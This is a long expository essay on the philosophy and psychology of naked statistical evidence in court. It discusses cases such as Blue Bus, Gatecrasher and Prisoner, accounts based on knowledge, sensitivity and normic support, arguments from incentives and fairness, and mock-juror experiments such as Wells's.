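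Enoch and colleagues agree that Smith's idea has merit, but they doubt that anyone understands the notion of a fact calling for explanation well enough to base a definition on it.

Suppose the police run a DNA profile from a crime scene through a database and it matches a man whom nothing else connects with the crime, which lawyers call a cold hit. If he is innocent, a laboratory mistake or a frame-up may explain the match, but he may also have matched by chance, which needs no further explanation. Smith's standard would therefore block a conviction based on the match alone, however rare the profile. A sensitivity standard would not block it if the man did leave the sample, because there would have been no match if he had not committed the crime. Smith does not say that convictions based on cold hits are wrong, and he allows that the conflict could instead be a reason to reject his standard.

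Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, argues that if a cold hit lacks normic support, so does virtually every other kind of evidence used in court. For example, two people's fingerprints might also be similar enough by chance to mislead an examiner. Smith, in *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, replies by detailing what his account implies for DNA, fingerprints and eyewitness identifications. Eyewitness identifications seem the hardest of these to distinguish from DNA matches. If a witness picks out an innocent man because the real culprit happened to look like him, Smith needs to count the resemblance as an explanation of her mistake. It is then unclear why a coincidentally shared profile would not equally explain a mistaken DNA match.

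### The student at the bullfight

Blome-Tillmann argues in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox* that bare statistics can give normic support. In his example, climate change threatens 98 per cent of insects but not the bark beetle. People would want to know why the bark beetle is an exception, so the statistic gives normic support to the false claim that it is under threat. If someone had drawn an insect at random and got a bark beetle, the draw would need no explanation. He suspects that Smith's account works in Gatecrasher only because the organisers chose their defendant at random.

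He therefore changes the story. The organisers of a bullfight count 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 300 paid. Anonymous opponents of bullfighting claim responsibility for the gatecrashing in flyers they left in the arena. The organisers sue Luis, a 22-year-old political science student who was photographed in the seats. They produce figures showing that 86 per cent of people aged 20 to 25 disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83 per cent of people with a background in the social sciences or humanities. The argument is then as follows.

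1. If Luis gatecrashed, the protest explains why he was there.
2. If he paid, his presence needs some other explanation. Perhaps his sister was one of the bullfighters, or he was writing a term paper.
3. The evidence therefore calls for more explanation if he paid than if he did not, so it gives normic support to the claim that he gatecrashed.
4. That claim is also more probable than not, so Smith's standard would allow a civil court to hold Luis liable.
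5. But it would be as wrong to hold him liable on these figures as it was in the original case.

Smith could dispute the second step. By the organisers' figures, about one in seven people of Luis's age do not disapprove of bullfighting. Luis may just happen to be one of them, and a young man who likes bullfights needs no special reason to buy a ticket. Blome-Tillmann compares a political science student at a bullfight to a meadow that seems to contain a sheep and does not, and he would presumably answer that the two are equally puzzling. Neither side can settle the matter without a better account of what needs explaining, and Enoch and colleagues had complained that such an account was missing.

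The case against Luis also depends heavily on the flyers. Without them, his likely dislike of bullfighting would give him no more reason to climb the fence than to buy a ticket. The flyers are trace evidence of a protest, although not of his part in it, so the case against him does not rest on frequencies alone. Some readers may therefore find a verdict against him less objectionable than one against the rodeo spectator. The bark beetle is the clearer example, and it does show that a frequency can make an exception call for explanation.

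Blome-Tillmann also considers whether Smith could repair the definition by requiring the disputed fact to explain the evidence. Requiring it to explain all the evidence is too strict. When a police officer testifies that she saw John climb the rodeo fence, his climbing it explains her testimony, but it does not explain why the organisers issued no tickets, which is also part of the evidence. The requirement is too weak if the fact has to explain only some of the evidence. Suppose that, unknown to the court, the defendant caused all the other gatecrashing. His offence then helps to explain the headcount, so the headcount would become proof against him. Blome-Tillmann concludes that philosophers should stop looking for a substitute for knowledge and begin with knowledge.

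His positive proposal, as Ross reports it, is that courts should give verdicts only on evidence that raises the probability that they know the defendant is responsible. Ross doubts that this rule excludes statistical evidence. Even if the fleet figures alone can never give a court knowledge, they add to its justification, and so may make it more likely that the court knows who is responsible. He allows that this objection may not defeat the proposal, because a concern with knowledge might still support a rule against relying on evidence that by its nature cannot provide it.

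### Ruling out alternatives

Georgi Gardiner draws on a different idea from the theory of knowledge, the "relevant alternatives" account. On this account, a person who knows something can rule out the ways of being wrong that deserve attention, but may ignore far-fetched ones. Someone can know that an animal at the zoo is a zebra without checking whether it is a painted mule. Gardiner holds that the evidence in a trial must rule out the possibilities of error that a court cannot properly ignore, though she does not say that courts must have knowledge. In a civil case, these are the most significant possibilities, which she identifies partly by the usual ways such claims turn out to be false and by what a judge would most expect to see. A higher standard of proof requires the evidence to rule out more possibilities.

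In Blue Bus, the claim would most obviously be false if the bus was red, and the fleet figures don't rule that out. If a witness says he saw a blue bus, he might still have lied or misperceived the colour, but a court may ignore those possibilities unless something in the case makes them worth considering. This works well for an ordinary witness, but the passer-by is again a problem. If everyone knows that he gets three colours in ten wrong, a mistake about the colour is the first thing a judge would think of. Either his testimony also fails to prove the claim, or evidence can rule out an alternative that still has a probability of 0.3. In the second case, Gardiner would have to explain why the fleet figures don't rule out a red bus, which has a probability of only 0.2 given those figures.

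Pardo also objects that Gardiner's test does not describe what courts do now, though he allows that the law might have reasons to adopt it. American courts decide the case that the parties present, as the Supreme Court repeated in 2025 in *Clark v. Sweeney*, and a jury need not consider explanations that neither side offered. When both sides offer plausible accounts, a civil plaintiff only has to show that hers is better. Requiring her to rule out the defendant's account would in effect raise the standard to something like clear and convincing evidence.

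### Knowing that liability is probable

The proposals so far require a special kind of evidence that the defendant did it. That is easier to accept in a criminal trial than in a civil one, where a plaintiff can win even though the jury has serious doubts. Sarah Moss responds by changing what the jury has to know. She argues that people can know probabilistic facts, such as that it will probably rain. Proof by a preponderance of the evidence then requires the jury to know that the defendant is probably liable. A juror's degree of belief in liability must be above 0.5 and must amount to knowledge.

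One advantage of Moss's account is that a proper verdict can be false, since someone can know that a company is probably liable when it is not. A juror who hears a credible witness can know that the bus was probably blue. A juror who has only the fleet figures may be 80 per cent confident that it was blue, but Moss can deny that she knows it was probably blue, because probabilistic knowledge also requires ruling out certain possibilities of error.

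The lottery makes this denial difficult to accept. Enoch and colleagues say that a ticket holder may well know that her ticket is highly unlikely to have won, even though she does not know that it has lost. If so, a juror in the prison yard case can apparently know that the defendant is very probably guilty. Moss has to find a possible error that the juror must rule out but the ticket holder need not. She might say that the juror owes it to the defendant to take seriously the possibility that he is the exception, and that the ticket holder has no such duty. That may be right, but the explanation would then rely on a moral duty as well as the theory of knowledge.

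Pardo objects that Moss's test puts too much of the risk of error on the party with the burden of proof. A jury may reasonably find the plaintiff's account better than the defendant's without knowing that its probability is above one half, and under Moss's test the plaintiff would then lose. The test would also disadvantage criminal defendants, because they must prove some defences by a preponderance of the evidence.

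### Why a court should want knowledge

Enoch and colleagues think sensitive beliefs are better than insensitive ones, other things being equal, but they deny that courts should pursue sensitivity or knowledge for its own sake. Excluding good statistical evidence makes verdicts less accurate. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their own children to live under. In the first, courts convict only when they know the accused is guilty, or only on sensitive or normically supported evidence. In the second, courts ignore these conditions but are less likely to convict an innocent person. Enoch and colleagues consider choosing the first system a kind of fetishism. A wrongful conviction does as much harm whether or not it calls for explanation.

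Smith's proposal does not require quite this choice, because he would add a condition to the existing threshold. The added condition could prevent convictions but not create any, so, other things being equal, it could not make an innocent person more likely to go to prison. More guilty people would go free, but criminal law already accepts some of that to protect the innocent. The objection to his proposal is much stronger in civil cases, where mistakes in either direction count equally. In the earlier example of 100 bus accidents, refusing to rely on the fleet figures produced 80 mistakes instead of 20.

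David Papineau goes further in *The Disvalue of Knowledge*, where, as Ross notes, he is sceptical about the preoccupation with knowledge in epistemology generally, as well as in debates about statistics in court. The lottery gives his scepticism some support. Both ticket holders have the same chance of having won, so both should sell their tickets for the same small sum, even though only one knows that hers is worthless. If knowledge makes no difference to what people should sensibly do, the lottery comparison may explain their distrust of statistical verdicts without justifying it.

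One answer is that a court declares that the defendant did it, as well as acting on a probability. Many philosophers hold that people should assert only what they know. If a verdict is an assertion, a court that relies on a probability alone asserts more than it is entitled to. Smith describes someone who tells Joe's family, friends and employer that he is a thief, knowing only that 99 of the 100 televisions were stolen. That person wrongs Joe, even though no court is involved.

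Enoch and colleagues considered a similar argument by the legal scholar Hock Lai Ho and asked why courts should tolerate more mistakes to comply with the rules of assertion. A legal system could also avoid the problem by having juries announce only that guilt was 99 per cent probable. Juries would then assert nothing they did not know, but the prisoner would have just as much reason to object to his sentence, so his complaint seems to be about the punishment more than the announcement.

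Lara Buchak and Clayton Littlejohn offer a reason that does concern punishment. They hold that a person may blame someone only if she believes outright that he did wrong, and that high confidence is not enough. This would explain why a criminal court needs more than a probability, but it does little to explain why a court would need more than that to make a bus company pay for an injury. Enoch and colleagues allow that knowledge might matter to the law indirectly through blame, though in 2012 they thought too many details were missing.

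Knowledge may be the wrong standard even for criminal trials. *Norms of criminal conviction* argues that a juror can properly vote to convict even if the verdict is false or she does not personally believe the defendant is guilty. It also argues that knowledge is not enough, because of the rules that exclude evidence. For instance, a juror might know that the defendant is guilty only because of a confession that the judge has told her to disregard.

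Pardo treats knowledge as an aim of legal proof instead of a requirement. In his example, the police plant cocaine on a man and a jury convicts him of possessing cocaine. Unknown to the police and the jury, he knowingly had cocaine of his own when he was arrested. The verdict is true, and the jury had good evidence for it, but the evidence has nothing to do with what makes it true, as with the sheep behind the hill. Ho objected in 2025 that the verdict is false, because the charge concerned the planted drugs. Pardo replies that American juries have to decide only whether the defendant knowingly possessed the type of drug named in the charge. He adds that American law gives a defendant a new trial if crucial evidence is later found to have been defective, even when other evidence shows that he was guilty.

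This suggests that, in law, a verdict should be connected with the truth as well as match it. But a new trial also discourages the police from planting evidence and lets the defendant answer the real case against him, so the rule does not show that courts value the connection for its own sake.

In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, Enoch and his co-authors return to the charge of "knowledge-fetishism". Pardo offers a possible counterexample to their view that the law should never give up accuracy for an epistemic benefit. Jurors sometimes disbelieve witnesses because of their race or sex, which wrongs those witnesses as people capable of knowing things. Some people would accept slightly less accurate verdicts if that would remove a great deal of this injustice. The example is a good reason to care about how jurors reason, but it does little to support requiring knowledge in Blue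 Bus, since relying on a company's share of the fleet does not wrong any witness. Enoch and his co-authors themselves distrust statistical verdicts because such verdicts weaken the incentive to obey the law.

The table sets out how the evidence in the main cases fares under each condition.

| Condition | Blue Bus, fleet share only | Blue Bus, witness only | Gatecrasher and Prisoner | Cold-hit DNA match |
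|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Fails | Passes if he would have called a red bus red | Fails, unless a gatecrasher would otherwise have stayed away | Passes if the defendant left the sample |
| Safety | Fails | Passes if the verdict is true and could not easily have been false | Fails | Depends on whether a chance match could easily have happened |
| Normic support | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
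| Relevant alternatives | Fails | Passes if no obvious source of error remains | Fails | Depends on whether a court may ignore a chance match |
| Probabilistic knowledge | Fails if the juror must rule out a red bus | Can pass | Fails if the juror must rule out that the defendant is the exception | Depends on whether the juror must rule out a chance match |

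## The view that such verdicts distort incentives or treat people unfairly

Someone who thinks that courts should not pursue knowledge for its own sake may still want them to reject the fleet figures. A rule that lets bare statistics decide cases affects how people behave long before any trial, and it puts some innocent people at greater risk of mistaken verdicts than others. Either effect could be a reason against the rule, even if the stated probability is correct.

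### Why the spectator should buy a ticket

The argument from incentives was first made about character evidence, not statistical evidence. American courts usually will not let a prosecutor use a defendant's bad character to prove that he committed a particular crime, though they do consider his record at sentencing. In 2001 the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico explained this by the incentives of someone deciding whether to break the law. That person cannot change his past, and if it will count against him at trial whether or not he offends, the threat of punishment gives him less reason to hold back.

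Enoch and colleagues extend this reasoning to John, who is deciding whether to buy a ticket for a stadium event at which 98 per cent of the crowd will not have paid. His choice barely affects that percentage. If courts convict on it, they will convict him even if he buys a ticket, so he has little reason to buy one. If nearly everyone else had paid, the percentage would help to clear him even if he had climbed the fence, so he would again have little reason to pay.

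Suppose that a ticket costs $20 and that a spectator whom the court finds liable must pay a sum *F*. Let *c* be the chance that the court finds John liable if he climbs, and *i* the chance if he pays. Buying a ticket is the cheaper choice when

(*c* − *i*) × *F* > $20.

| What decides the case | Chance of liability if he climbs | Chance of liability if he pays | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The headcount, which makes everyone liable | 1 | 1 | 0 |
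| A witness who is right 80 per cent of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Nothing, because the court dismisses every claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If liability rests on the witness, any penalty above about $33 makes buying a ticket cheaper than sneaking in. If it rests on the headcount, no penalty is high enough to do that, and a higher one only costs honest spectators more. John could still avoid liability by going home, so relying on the headcount discourages people from attending but gives those who attend no reason to pay.

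The last row is a problem for the argument, because a court that dismisses every claim gives John no reason to pay either. If the headcount is the only evidence anyone could have, his incentives are equally bad under both rules. The argument is stronger when a witness might come forward. Suppose one says she saw John buy a ticket. Her testimony lowers the odds that he climbed in, from 49 to 1 to about 12 to 1, so a civil court that followed the arithmetic would still find him liable. If the law treats the headcount as insufficient on its own, her testimony clears him, which gives him a reason to pay.

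Christian Dahlman also bases his objection on incentives. He defends the use of Bayes' rule in court, so his position shows that a legal probabilist can reject these verdicts. He accepts that the probability may be correct and high enough to meet the standard of proof, but argues that a verdict based on it gives people no incentive to behave lawfully.

The argument is closely related to the sensitivity condition. Before the event, John asks whether the court will leave him alone if he pays. After he has climbed the fence, the court can ask whether it would have left him alone if he had paid, which is the test of sensitivity. Enoch and colleagues think this explains why sensitivity matters to the law for practical reasons, even though knowledge does not matter to it.

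In Cohen's original numbers, with 499 payers among 1,000 spectators, each gatecrasher's choice does affect the verdicts. If one of them had paid, the probability that any given spectator had gatecrashed would have been exactly one half, and the organisers would have lost every case. But nobody climbing a fence could know that, so it would not have affected his decision.

### Where the incentive argument stops

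Enoch and colleagues acknowledge several complications for their own argument. John might keep his ticket as proof, or a camera might film him on the fence, so his conduct can still affect the outcome where courts accept statistics. A rule that uses people's records against them weakens the incentives of those who already have a record, but gives everyone else a reason not to acquire one. They also concede that the argument seems to apply to evidence of motive. A man who stands to inherit from his aunt has that motive whether or not he kills her, yet hardly anyone objects to a jury hearing about it.

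The incentive problem also depends on the type of offence. At the stadium, other people will climb the fence whatever John does, so the headcount will be available as evidence against him either way. Many other crimes don't happen if the would-be offender decides against them, so nobody will need statistics to find a culprit. Enoch and Fisher (2015), in *Sense and “sensitivity”*, therefore suggest that whether a court admits statistical evidence should depend on the offence or misconduct alleged. DNA evidence largely escapes the problem, because someone who stays away from a crime leaves no DNA there, and an offender can seldom predict whether investigators will find a sample that matches his.

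A more basic objection is that a court should not acquit a guilty person just because convicting him would not deter anyone. A murderer who planned to turn himself in afterwards was not deterred by the threat of prison, but he still deserves punishment. Shaviro makes the point with a rape trial where only consent is disputed. A false conviction punishes an innocent man, and a false acquittal may unjustly humiliate the victim. Both errors are injustices even if the verdict does not affect anyone's later behavior.

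Defenders of the incentive argument can reply that a rule may let some guilty people go free in order to prevent more wrongdoing. Courts already exclude reliable evidence to deter police misconduct. But defenders need evidence that rejecting bare statistics prevents wrongdoing, and the last row of the table shows that sometimes it would not. Enoch and colleagues accept that their account gives no reason to treat statistics as worse than other evidence when the benefits are missing or are outweighed by others. They would attribute any remaining discomfort to a concern with knowledge, which they think the law should not share.

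The incentive argument applies to the Prisoner case, because a prisoner who sees 98 others rush the guard has no reason to hold back if a court will convict him anyway. But people would probably object just as strongly to convicting him if he had been asleep when the attack began and had nothing to decide. The incentive argument therefore gives a reason for the legal rule but doesn't fully explain why convicting that prisoner seems wrong.

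### The largest firm pays for everyone

John decides whether to commit a particular offence, whereas the Blue Bus company decides what precautions to take, how long its drivers work and how many buses to run. Enoch and colleagues recognise this difference and leave open how the considerations balance out in cases like the company's.

Richard Posner, the judge who called all evidence probabilistic, pointed out that if a market share above one half is enough for liability, the bus company with that share will pay for every accident in which nobody can identify the bus, and its rivals will pay for none.

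Suppose that Blue Bus has 80 buses, Red Bus has 20, and each bus causes one unidentified accident that costs a pedestrian $1,000. If courts hold Blue Bus liable for all 100 accidents because it probably caused each one, it pays $1,250 a bus and Red Bus pays nothing. Red Bus can then charge lower fares without being any safer or better run. It also benefits if its buses are hard to recognise. If Red Bus grew to more than half the market, it would have to pay for every unidentified accident instead. Blue Bus could avoid liability by splitting into two firms with 40 buses each, because no firm would then be more likely than not to have caused a given accident.

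A court could correct the totals through proportional liability, which makes each company pay in proportion to its share. Ross defends this rule as a matter of justice, and some courts have applied it to drug manufacturers. For each accident, the Blue Bus company would pay $800 and the Red Bus company $200. Over 100 accidents, they would pay $80,000 and $20,000, which is the harm each caused.

The individual payments are less accurate than the totals, as in Ross's own example. Each company pays $16,000 for accidents that the other caused (20 × $800 and 80 × $200). These payments total $32,000, compared with the $20,000 that the Blue Bus company pays for the other company's accidents when it pays for everything.

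Proportional liability also weakens the companies' incentives to be careful. The last two columns of the table show how much a company saves in payments by preventing one of its own accidents, if the shares stay fixed.

| Rule | Blue Bus company pays | Red Bus company pays | Blue saves per accident prevented | Red saves per accident prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Larger firm pays in full | $100,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
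| Each pays by share | $80,000 | $20,000 | $800 | $200 |
| Court dismisses every claim | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Responsible firm pays, if identified | $80,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the Red Bus company became careless and caused 40 accidents instead of 20, the total would rise to 120. The company would still pay 20 per cent of the total cost, or $24,000, for $40,000 of harm, while its rival would pay $96,000 for $80,000 of harm. Paying by fleet share therefore matches the harm each company causes only if their buses are equally dangerous. A court could use each company's accident record instead of its fleet size, but it would need to know which company caused the earlier accidents.

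The table also shows that the incentive argument against holding John liable does not apply to the bus company. When the larger firm pays in full, it has a full incentive to prevent its own accidents, because each one it prevents means one fewer claim. The court would have found against it even if a red bus had been responsible, but that does not make care pointless the way it made buying a ticket pointless for John. Under this rule, only the smaller firm is not deterred, whereas dismissing the claims deters neither firm. Posner's objection therefore supports dividing the damages better than it supports refusing to award any.

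### Cancer at a factory

Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021) argue in *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law* that Enoch and his co-authors are wrong about incentives in some important ways. They think the incentive-based case for statistical liability is much stronger in toxic torts, where a business may have made many people ill through a harmful substance, than in Blue Bus.

Kaye (1982), in *The Limits of the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard*, discusses a factory whose workers develop stomach cancer more often than other people. Suppose 30 workers have the cancer and ten of them would have developed it anyway. The factory caused the other 20 cases, but nobody can tell which ones they are, so the probability that it caused any given worker's cancer is two thirds. A court applying the ordinary civil standard would make the factory pay for all 30. If only 18 workers were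 ill, the probability would be 8 in 18, and the factory would pay nothing for the eight cancers it caused.

Under the ordinary standard, a factory can nearly double the cancer rate without paying, but once it more than doubles the rate, it pays for every case, including those it did not cause. The economist Steven Shavell called the second result "crushing liability" because it could close a factory whose products were worth more than the harm it did. One remedy is to make the factory pay each sick worker two thirds of the loss. Its total payment then equals the loss from the 20 extra cancers, and preventing one of them saves it the full cost of that cancer. However, Kaye notes that employers may already pay for the danger through higher wages.

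Kaye does not generally favour dividing damages by probability, though he accepts it in certain cases with several defendants. He thinks the usual threshold is right in most cases with one possible defendant. When one of several defendants certainly caused the injury, he would ordinarily make the likeliest one pay everything, even if its probability is below one half. For example, suppose three companies have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the buses. The expected amount paid by companies that did nothing wrong is $600 if the largest pays the full $1,000, and $655 if the three divide the payment by share. Dismissing the claim leaves the pedestrian with a certain loss of $1,000. Kaye's rule minimises expected mistakes in each case, but it is also the most exposed to Posner's objection, because the largest company would pay every time.

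### Verdicts that the public can accept

Nesson, who devised the prison yard case, offered another argument from deterrence in 1985. He thought the law influences conduct by making it known that people who do certain things will have to answer for them. A verdict has this effect only if the public accepts it as a statement about what happened. If people take it only as a statement that the evidence was strong enough, they learn to avoid leaving evidence rather than to obey the law.

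In an ordinary trial, people who were not in court have a reason to defer to the jury, which watched the witnesses and weighed a mixture of evidence that others can't easily reassess. They have no such reason in Blue Bus, because everyone who hears that the company owns 80 per cent of the buses knows as much as the jurors, including that there is a one in five chance that the bus was red. The public will therefore see a verdict against the company as a bet that the bus was blue.

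One objection to Nesson's argument is that it seems to put the appearance of truth above truth. A court that prefers the 70 per cent witness to the fleet figure because his mistakes are harder to see will make more mistakes while appearing to make fewer. Shaviro considered several moral arguments against statistical verdicts, including that they gamble with the defendant's liberty and that they admit uncertainty too openly. He concluded that all these arguments amount to wanting the risk of error to be less visible, and called this "squeamishness rather than coherent morality".

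Nesson can answer that appearances matter to deterrence because people act on what they believe about the courts. But the public might also lose confidence in a court that ruled against an injured pedestrian whose claim was probably true. And if nothing else is wrong with statistical verdicts, the public's distrust of them is a prejudice, and courts might do better to correct it than to accommodate it. Nesson's argument is more persuasive about crimes than about bus accidents, because a manager deciding whether to repair the brakes cares about what the company will have to pay, whether or not the public believes that a blue bus was involved.

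### Risks that fall on innocent members of a group

Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil argued in 2020 that profile evidence is unfair to innocent defendants. Such evidence shows that a defendant belongs to a type of person who commits the crime more often than others. In their view, an innocent defendant has a right not to face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants charged with similar crimes. They argued that profile evidence violates this right even if the correlation is reliable and the jury is not prejudiced.

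Suppose that one in three suspects from group A is guilty of carrying drugs, and one in 11 from group B. A test always detects a guilty suspect and wrongly implicates 5 per cent of innocent ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 20. The court convicts when the probability of guilt is above 0.9. If it considers group membership, a positive test raises that probability to 0.91 for a member of group A and to 0.67 for a member of group B. An innocent suspect from group A therefore has a 5 per cent risk of conviction, while one from group B has none.

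If the two groups have equal numbers of suspects and the court ignores membership, the probability after a positive test is 0.84 for everyone. The court then needs further evidence against every suspect, and some guilty members of group A may go free. Accuracy and equal treatment conflict whenever the groups really differ. Ross, following Andreas Mogensen, adds that relying on statistics about race or sex may be part of a pattern of oppressing certain groups.

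Di Bello and O'Neil hold that eyewitness, trace and motive evidence do not violate the right. This is plausible for many eyewitness mistakes, since nobody can usually predict which innocent person a witness will pick out, but it is harder to accept for motive. An innocent man known to hate the victim is in more danger of a mistaken conviction than his neighbours, and he may not have chosen his feelings any more than a member of group A chose his group.

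Their argument is not limited to naked statistical evidence, because it counts against profile evidence even when the prosecutor has other evidence, as with the drug test. It applies less clearly to Prisoner, where the 99 per cent figure concerns everyone in the yard and does not depend on race, sex or any other social group. The one innocent prisoner faces a higher risk of wrongful conviction than innocent people accused of better-documented killings, but so does anyone unlucky enough to be near a crime.

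Another objection is that verdicts based on statistics fail to treat people as individuals. David Wasserman argued in 1991 that convicting a spectator because other people climbed the fence disregards his freedom to act differently from them. The usual reply is that a court can treat the crowd's behaviour as evidence of what he did without assuming that he had no choice. Similarly, a friend who predicts that he will vote as he always has does not deny that he could change his mind.

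In *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, Bolinger connects fairness with control. She compares testimony about Alex from a witness who is 80 per cent likely to be right with a statistic showing that 80 per cent of the people in a group that includes Alex are guilty. She suggests that neither is inherently better evidence, but that a conclusion needs more support when a mistake would be more serious. Relying on the statistic creates a new risk for everyone in the group, including innocent members. Evidence from Alex's own voluntary behaviour raises less concern, because people can reduce their exposure to it by behaving differently. This would also explain John's complaint about the headcount, since he could protect himself from it only by staying at home.

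Numerically, a rule that the larger firm always pays treats the Blue Bus company at least as unequally as the suspects in group A are treated. But the company chose to run 80 buses and earns fares from all of them, and it can insure against the claims or raise its prices to cover them. A civil judgment also reflects little on its character, and large bus companies have no history of being oppressed. Wasserman's argument barely applies, since nobody thinks the verdict denies a company's free will.

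These differences do not depend only on whether the defendant is a person or a company. A driver who owns eight of a town's ten taxis chose the size of his fleet, as a company does, but he may have no insurance and could lose his house over an accident that one of the other two taxis caused. He has a stronger complaint about paying in full than a large company has. Making him pay in proportion to his share of the taxis would reduce the sum but would not resolve that complaint.

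## How people judge statistical evidence in experiments

Almost every argument so far has relied on the reaction that it would be wrong to make the Blue Bus company pay. Philosophers usually report their own reaction and assume others share it. Psychologists have tested this assumption by asking people to act as jurors. They have also studied whether people who reject the statistics misunderstand them, or understand them but want something more.

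People can misunderstand statistical evidence. Thompson and Schumann (1987) showed participants two fallacious arguments about how to interpret such evidence, and most of them missed the error in at least one. Presenting the figures as conditional probabilities led to more mistakes in favour of the prosecution, while presenting them as percentages led to more in favour of the defence. Someone who misjudges what a statistic proves might reject it for that reason alone. We can check this explanation using a 1992 study by the psychologist Gary Wells, because he asked each participant for both a probability and a verdict.

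### The bus and the dog

In Wells's story, Mrs Prob is walking her dog along a county road when a swerving bus kills the dog. She is colour-blind and cannot say what colour the bus was. Only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company use the road, and she sues the Blue Bus Company. Wells told his mock jurors to apply the preponderance standard and gave different groups different evidence about the bus.

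*The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) reprints a version that uses a log book. An attendant at a weigh station about ten minutes' drive from where the dog died recorded a blue bus ten minutes before the accident. The company's lawyer then shows that 20 per cent of the attendant's entries are wrong.

Participants put the probability that a blue bus killed the dog at about 80 per cent in all four versions below, but their verdicts differed greatly.

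| Version | Evidence about the bus | Found the company liable |
|---|---|---:|
| Traffic | The company accounts for 80 per cent of the traffic on the road | 8% |
| Log book | The attendant, who is right 80 per cent of the time, recorded a blue bus | 67% |
| Tyre tracks | The tracks match eight of the ten blue buses and two of the ten grey ones | Under 20% |
| Tyre tracks with a belief | An official using a method that is right 80 per cent of the time believes that a blue bus did it | Nearly 70% |

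Psychologists call this pattern the Wells effect. It counts against a simple threshold model of jurors, in which each juror updates a probability as the evidence comes in and compares the result with the standard of proof. If that model were right, two groups with the same probabilities and the same standard should give the same verdicts.

Perhaps the average estimates were equal but the log-book group's varied more, and everyone used a private threshold well above one half. The legal threshold of one half would still not explain the verdicts. If a group's estimates average 80 per cent, at least 60 per cent of its members must have given a figure above one half. With fewer, the average would be below 80 even if all of them had said 100 and everyone else had said 50. Under the legal threshold, then, at least 60 per cent of the traffic group should have ruled against the company.

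Some participants may have misunderstood the standard of proof. Tripp, an undergraduate working with the psychologist Hal Arkes, gave 152 students a definition of preponderance as more than 50 per cent of the evidence and immediately asked them what it meant. Thirty-eight got it wrong. Such confusion could reduce verdicts against the company in every version of the case, but it doesn't explain the gap between versions. After Tripp excluded those students, 44 per cent of log-book readers still held the company liable, compared with 24 per cent of tyre-track readers.

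A probabilist could also doubt that the reported probabilities were sincere. The text practically gives participants the figure of 80 per cent, so they might have copied it while privately believing something lower. Tripp's results make this less likely. When the evidence was 80 per cent accurate, tyre-track readers gave an average probability of 77 per cent and log-book readers 69 per cent. The lower figure is sensible, since the bus on the scales may not have been the bus that hit the dog. Yet the log-book readers ruled against the company more often. Depending on how much Tripp had asked them to memorise, 46 to 73 per cent of them ruled against it, compared with 29 to 46 per cent of the tyre-track readers. The groups were small, and the difference at this level of accuracy could be due to chance.

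### Tracks that a bus left behind

The tyre-track version matters more to the philosophical debate than the traffic version because the bus that killed the dog left the tracks, so the evidence is not naked. The tracks are also about as sensitive as the log book. If a grey bus had been responsible, there is an 80 per cent chance that it would have been one of the eight whose tyres do not match. A theory that requires only trace evidence, or only sensitivity, should therefore allow a verdict against the company, but more than four in five participants refused to give one. Thomson's theory is harder to apply, because the Blue Bus Company's ownership of the bus would explain the tracks only to the extent that each company tends to buy its own kind of tyre. Smith's normic support fits the result best, because two grey buses have matching tyres and one of them could have been on the road without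 any special explanation.

Wells had a different explanation, which he called fact-to-evidence reasoning. He proposed that evidence affects a verdict only if what the juror supposes about the disputed fact changes what she can believe about the evidence. A juror who supposes that a grey bus killed the dog can still accept that the tracks match eight blue buses and two grey ones, but she can't accept the official's belief that a blue bus did it, because he would be mistaken. Wells's test resembles the test of sensitivity, but it depends on whether the report about the tracks would still be true if a grey bus had left them, rather than on whether the tracks would have been different.

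### Imagining a grey bus

Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, tested several rival explanations, including that jurors prefer to rely on a person's opinion and that they want someone to draw the conclusion for them. According to Tripp's summary, participants accepted a conclusion from a computer program as readily as one from a human witness, and whether a witness stated a conclusion at all made no significant difference.

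The best-supported explanation is the ease-of-simulation hypothesis, which says that jurors are reluctant to rule against a defendant when they can easily imagine that someone else did it. Niedermeier and colleagues compared the original tyre-track version with one in which the tracks partially matched a single blue bus and a single grey bus, and tests gave an 80 per cent chance that it was the blue one. Both groups thought it about 80 per cent likely that a blue bus was responsible, but 25 per cent found the blue bus company liable in the original version and 47 per cent in the new one. Participants also said it was easier to imagine a grey bus killing the dog in the original version, where the tracks completely matched two grey buses.

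An older experiment by Dale Miller and his colleagues suggests how this might work. A child who likes only chocolate chip cookies promises to close his eyes and take whichever cookie he touches, and he comes back with a chocolate chip one. People were more suspicious that he had peeked when the jar held one chocolate chip cookie and 19 oatmeal ones than when it held ten and 190. The chance of picking a chocolate chip cookie without peeking is 5 per cent in both cases, but the second jar has ten he could pick instead of one.

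In another of the bus experiments, the defence lawyer asked whether a second bus could have driven over the scene and left its own tracks on top of the first. The official agreed that this was possible but said there was no sign of it. Participants who read this exchange were much less willing to hold the company liable, although their probability estimates stayed about the same. This result is hard to reconcile with fact-to-evidence reasoning, because the official's conclusion would be false if a grey bus was responsible, with or without the lawyer's question. The experiment also distinguishes ease of simulation from normic support, because the lawyer's question made it easy to picture a second bus covering the first one's tracks, but that would still be an unusual event in need of explanation.

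The first author's dissertation, *The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making* (Niedermeier, 1999), supports the hypothesis less clearly. It repeated the comparison between complete and partial matches with students who considered the Blue Bus Company first. Four of the 19 who read the complete-match version held the company liable, compared with seven of the 11 who read the partial-match version. But only the partial-match version had the official conclude that a blue bus killed the dog, so the two versions differed in more than how easy it was to imagine a grey bus. The earlier finding that stated conclusions make no significant difference reduces this concern but does not remove it.

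In an analysis that also included students who considered the Grey Bus Company first, controlling for how easily students could imagine a grey bus halved the effect of the version they read. Imagination therefore seems to explain at most part of the difference. It may explain less than this result suggests, because the students answered the question about imagination after giving their verdicts, and someone who has just cleared the company has a reason to say that a grey bus is easy to imagine.

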